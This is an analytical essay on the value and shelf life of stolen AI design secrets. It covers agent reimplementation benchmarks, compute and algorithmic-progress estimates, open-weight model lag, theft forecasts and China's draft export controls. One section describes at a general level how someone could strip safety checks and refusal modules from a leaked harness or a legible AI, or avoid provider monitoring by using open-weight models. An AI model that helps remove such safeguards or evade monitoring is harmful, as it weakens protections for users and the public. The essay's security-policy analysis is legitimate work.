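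Agents did better when they had the original code. CORE-Bench gives them a paper's code and data and asks them to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95 percent after grading errors were corrected by hand, and in December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved. The comparison with PaperBench is rough, because the agents had less to do and the model was newer. Still, a person who steals readable code can skip the step on which agents were weakest.

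All of these results are from 2025 and used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably understate how much an AI assistant could help a thief now. The tasks they tested are also ones that published papers describe fairly well. An internal design document might leave out more than a paper does, or it might explain more because it was written for colleagues.

Agents can improve a simple harness without a design to copy. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automatic system started with a harness that could only run commands and repeatedly revised it after studying its failures. The harness reached 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, close to what Anthropic reported for Claude Code. Adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while changing only the written instructions lowered it.

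This help makes an incomplete stolen design more dangerous than it used to be. But honest competitors have the same help and may soon reach a similar design on their own. The thief's advantage is greatest when the design contains something that agents can't easily rediscover, such as the results of expensive experiments.

### Editing out safeguards

Someone who can read a program can find its safety checks and delete them. After the leak, someone reported an altered copy of Claude Code, which anyone with the source code could have made. Such a copy is not necessarily much more dangerous than the official product.

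A person who wanted an unrestricted harness in 2026 did not need a leaked one. Many of the checks in a harness, such as asking for permission before the model deletes files, protect users from the model's mistakes, and users can often turn them off without editing the code. Gemini CLI, for example, has a setting called YOLO that lets the model act without asking. Barbaste and colleagues note that some open-source harnesses have hardly any checks to remove.

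Most protection against harmful requests comes from the model's refusals and from monitoring by the company that runs it, rather than from the harness. Both still apply when someone alters the harness, as long as it sends its requests to that company. A user can avoid the company's monitoring by connecting the harness to an open-weight model on a private computer, but then the model's abilities and refusals matter more than the harness.

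Leaked code might still help someone look for a way around those protections. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers understand how the company deploys its models. An attacker would still have to find a weakness, and Anthropic could change its servers without recalling copies of the harness.

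A complete legible AI would be different, because a thief would have the program that carries out its reasoning as well as the checks around it. If one module controlled refusals, a programmer might disable it in minutes. But a thief can also train away a neural network's safeguards, so legibility would only make removing a single safeguard somewhat faster and less expensive.

If the developers had deleted a dangerous ability, as the French proposal recommends, a thief would have to write the missing part. That might not take long, since three people with AI agents added tens of thousands of lines to the rewrite of Claude Code in a few days. But they had the original to copy from. A thief with a trimmed program would have only the surrounding code, which might show where the missing part belonged but not how it worked.

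Legibility makes a larger difference to someone who wants to change what a system can do. Mirai's new operators were able to add ways for it to spread because they could see how the existing ones fitted into the program. An engineer could likewise improve one component of a legible AI and test it, whereas someone who retrains a neural network can't reliably predict what else will change. Capable engineers with time to experiment are the most likely to benefit.

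## What AI design secrets are worth and how long they last

A stolen design is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it or would soon have had it anyway. In both cases, legibility can make the theft easier without greatly changing who ends up with the technology. How often that happens depends on how much AI methods are worth and how long they stay secret.

### What it takes to use a stolen method

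To use a stolen method, a thief needs computing power, data and engineers, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Computing power is the easiest of these to quantify. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

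Outsiders had expected a higher number, but 10^26 operations is still far more than a small group could run. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, a run of that size would take about 32,000 chips three months. The 250 chips that Linwei Ding could have bought with $8 million would take about 32 years.

The final training run can also be a small part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek used that hardware for other work too, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a thief could save a lot by skipping the failed experiments.

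Many AI innovations bring small or even negative benefits in small training runs and larger benefits as the runs grow, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared one such innovation, the transformer, with the LSTM, an older design. In runs of about 10^15 operations, the transformer was worth a sixfold increase in computing power. At 10^17 it was worth a 28-fold increase, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale its inventors used in 2017. A thief who stole the idea but could do only the smallest of these runs would have got about a fifteenth of the benefit estimated for the 2017 scale. A legible design that needed little training might not have this limit.

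### How much progress comes from better methods

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. A thief who takes a design does not necessarily get the data, so published rates of "algorithmic progress" somewhat overstate what a stolen design could provide.

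In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that takes 600 chips one year should take 100 the next. They used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that never took the same tests. They assumed that a model gets 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

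Other estimates are lower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving every eight months, which is a gain of about threefold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) suggests 4.5-fold a year, because reinforcement learning and better data had improved models' practical skills faster than the older measurements showed.

The table compares these rates with the growth in computing power for training, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at about fivefold a year. The two gains multiply, so each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product. If methods bring a threefold gain, for example, their share is log 3 divided by log 15.

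| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Methods' share of total growth | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3 times | 41% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* | 4.5 times | 48% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 53% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

These shares are probably too low for Anthropic. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. At fivefold growth a year, a leading model in 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10^27, at least 25 times as much as most of that year's Claude models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in ability, and *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that it accounts for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress.

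Computing power still matters greatly for inventing the next method. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require so much of it. A thief with modest resources might therefore use a stolen method successfully but fall behind again when others invent the next one.

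The disclosure worried some supporters of limits on computing power. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. Some of these plans would let developers publish their methods, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster able to use them. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more than 10^26. MIRI's draft treaty would still cover runs of about that size, because its limit is a hundred times lower. But if the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, the same results would fit under that limit in a little over two and a half years.

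### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead in methods is worth the yearly efficiency gain raised to the power of the lead in years. At a sixfold yearly gain, a six-month lead is worth a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 6. A company with that lead could match a rival's results with about 41 percent of the computing power.

Stealing everything the leader had learned in six months would be useful but wouldn't make up for a large shortage of chips. A recipient with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be at about a fourfold disadvantage. Most thieves would get much less than everything, and would need time to put it to use.

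Legibility can shorten this delay. If a competitor steals six months' worth of methods and needs three months to understand and rebuild them, only three months of the advantage remain, worth a factor of about 1.6. If clear code and explanations cut the work to one month, five months remain, worth about 2.1. The delays are invented, but they show why legibility matters more for a secret that lasts six months than for one that lasts six weeks. For a secret that would have lasted several years, a two-month difference in the delay hardly matters, and the main danger is that legibility makes the theft more likely.

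### How secrets run out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long an insight gives its owner an advantage. The advantage can end because something better replaces the insight or someone else discovers it. It lasts only weeks for some insights and may last years for others.

Leading developers tend to be close together in capability, so many design secrets lose their value quickly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the ten spanned a little over four months of progress.

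An insight also stays secret longer if outsiders can't see it at work. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a subtle training trick may leave no obvious sign in the finished model, whereas outsiders could easily notice and copy the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering.

AI companies treat even summary figures as valuable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that disclosing how much computation it used for training weakened the company's competitive position, but thought the public interest outweighed this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar judgement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) when he published how well OpenAI's models predict text, which he said "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

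Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A company could have outsiders check a legible design in the same way, but the public would have to trust reviewers who couldn't show their evidence.

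The secret of a legible design might stay valuable for an unusually long time. Many large teams are improving neural networks and often reach similar ideas, but very few people are trying to write general AI as readable code. If one of them succeeded, rivals might need years to work out how, unless news of the success persuaded them to put far more people on the problem. Theft would then speed up the design's spread much more than it usually does for a new way of training neural networks.

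### How quickly others matched reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. The company showed customers only a summary of the model's intermediate steps, partly for competitive reasons. But OpenAI explained in its announcement that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and did better with more training or more time to think.

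The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. In January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for the full version of o1. Google had released a reasoning model in December, and Anthropic followed in February.

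No public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the performance of V3 and R1 at least partly to new algorithms. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but American agencies allege that distillation had begun by the time R1 was trained. Learning that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek as much as any leak could have. DeepSeek then published its paper, so nobody needed to steal the basic method after that.

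Matching o1 on a mathematics test was easier than matching American models at paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. The general idea behind o1 spread in about four months, while the skill of turning it into a dependable product took about a year and a half. Some of that skill probably lies in data and training exercises that customers never see.

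Even developers who release their weights tend to keep this material secret. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

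### How far behind open-weight models are

By late 2026, anyone could download a model about as good as the best commercial ones had been a few months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla had estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

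The gap is wider in some dangerous fields, so an average can understate how long a particular ability stays out of general reach. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Cloutier and colleagues add that every test belongs to a particular period, so judging models from several years by one fixed set of tests misrepresents the gap.

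None of these figures measures leakage, because the scores look the same whether a developer closes the gap through distillation, published research, independent discovery or theft. But if the lag is three months, stealing a model saves the thief only about three months. That could still be enough for someone planning a single attack.

Downloadable models lag further behind the models companies keep to themselves. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own ability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Its internal models had gained 10.5 points between August and November, so at that rate the gap is about two months of progress. Someone who stole the internal model would thus be about five months ahead of anyone relying on downloadable models.

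A lead also gives a company time to be careful. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its weights. If that pushed the release back six weeks, it would use up nearly half of a 93-day lead. Leaks that shortened the lead would make such delays harder to justify to investors and governments.

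### Forecasts of theft

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right. Chinese companies matched several American advances in that time, but they would probably have matched some of them without any leak.

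*AI 2027* is easier to check. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025, with a separate *Security Forecast* by Romeo Dean. In the scenario, the leading American company is only at RAND's SL2 in early 2026, and China steals the weights of its best model in February 2027. That date is still two months away, and no leading company has confirmed such a theft yet. The known losses since the forecast are mostly of other kinds, such as the accidental release of Claude Code's source and the alleged distillation of Claude.

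The scenario also had the best Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026. By Mozilla's and Raschka's measures, Chinese companies have kept the gap somewhat smaller than that, without any confirmed theft of weights. This makes theft look less necessary for a country with good engineers, though distillation may explain part of their progress.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warned that unreleased models would be the most attractive targets. At the time, experts put China seven to ten months behind. The article also mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its AI worked. Staff conversations contained this know-how in readable form, which fits RAND's warning about how insights leak.

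### China's draft export controls

Governments would have little reason to restrict exports of AI methods if they thought the methods would spread immediately. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse.

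In 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added content-recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. This gave Beijing a say in whether a buyer could get TikTok's algorithm, even though competitors were free to develop their own.

Controls of this kind work on companies that apply for licences. They do little to stop an employee who remembers a method or secretly copies a file, except by making the punishment worse. The draft also exempts technology that developers have made public through papers or open-source releases, so the controls would not cover a legible design that a Chinese company had published in full.
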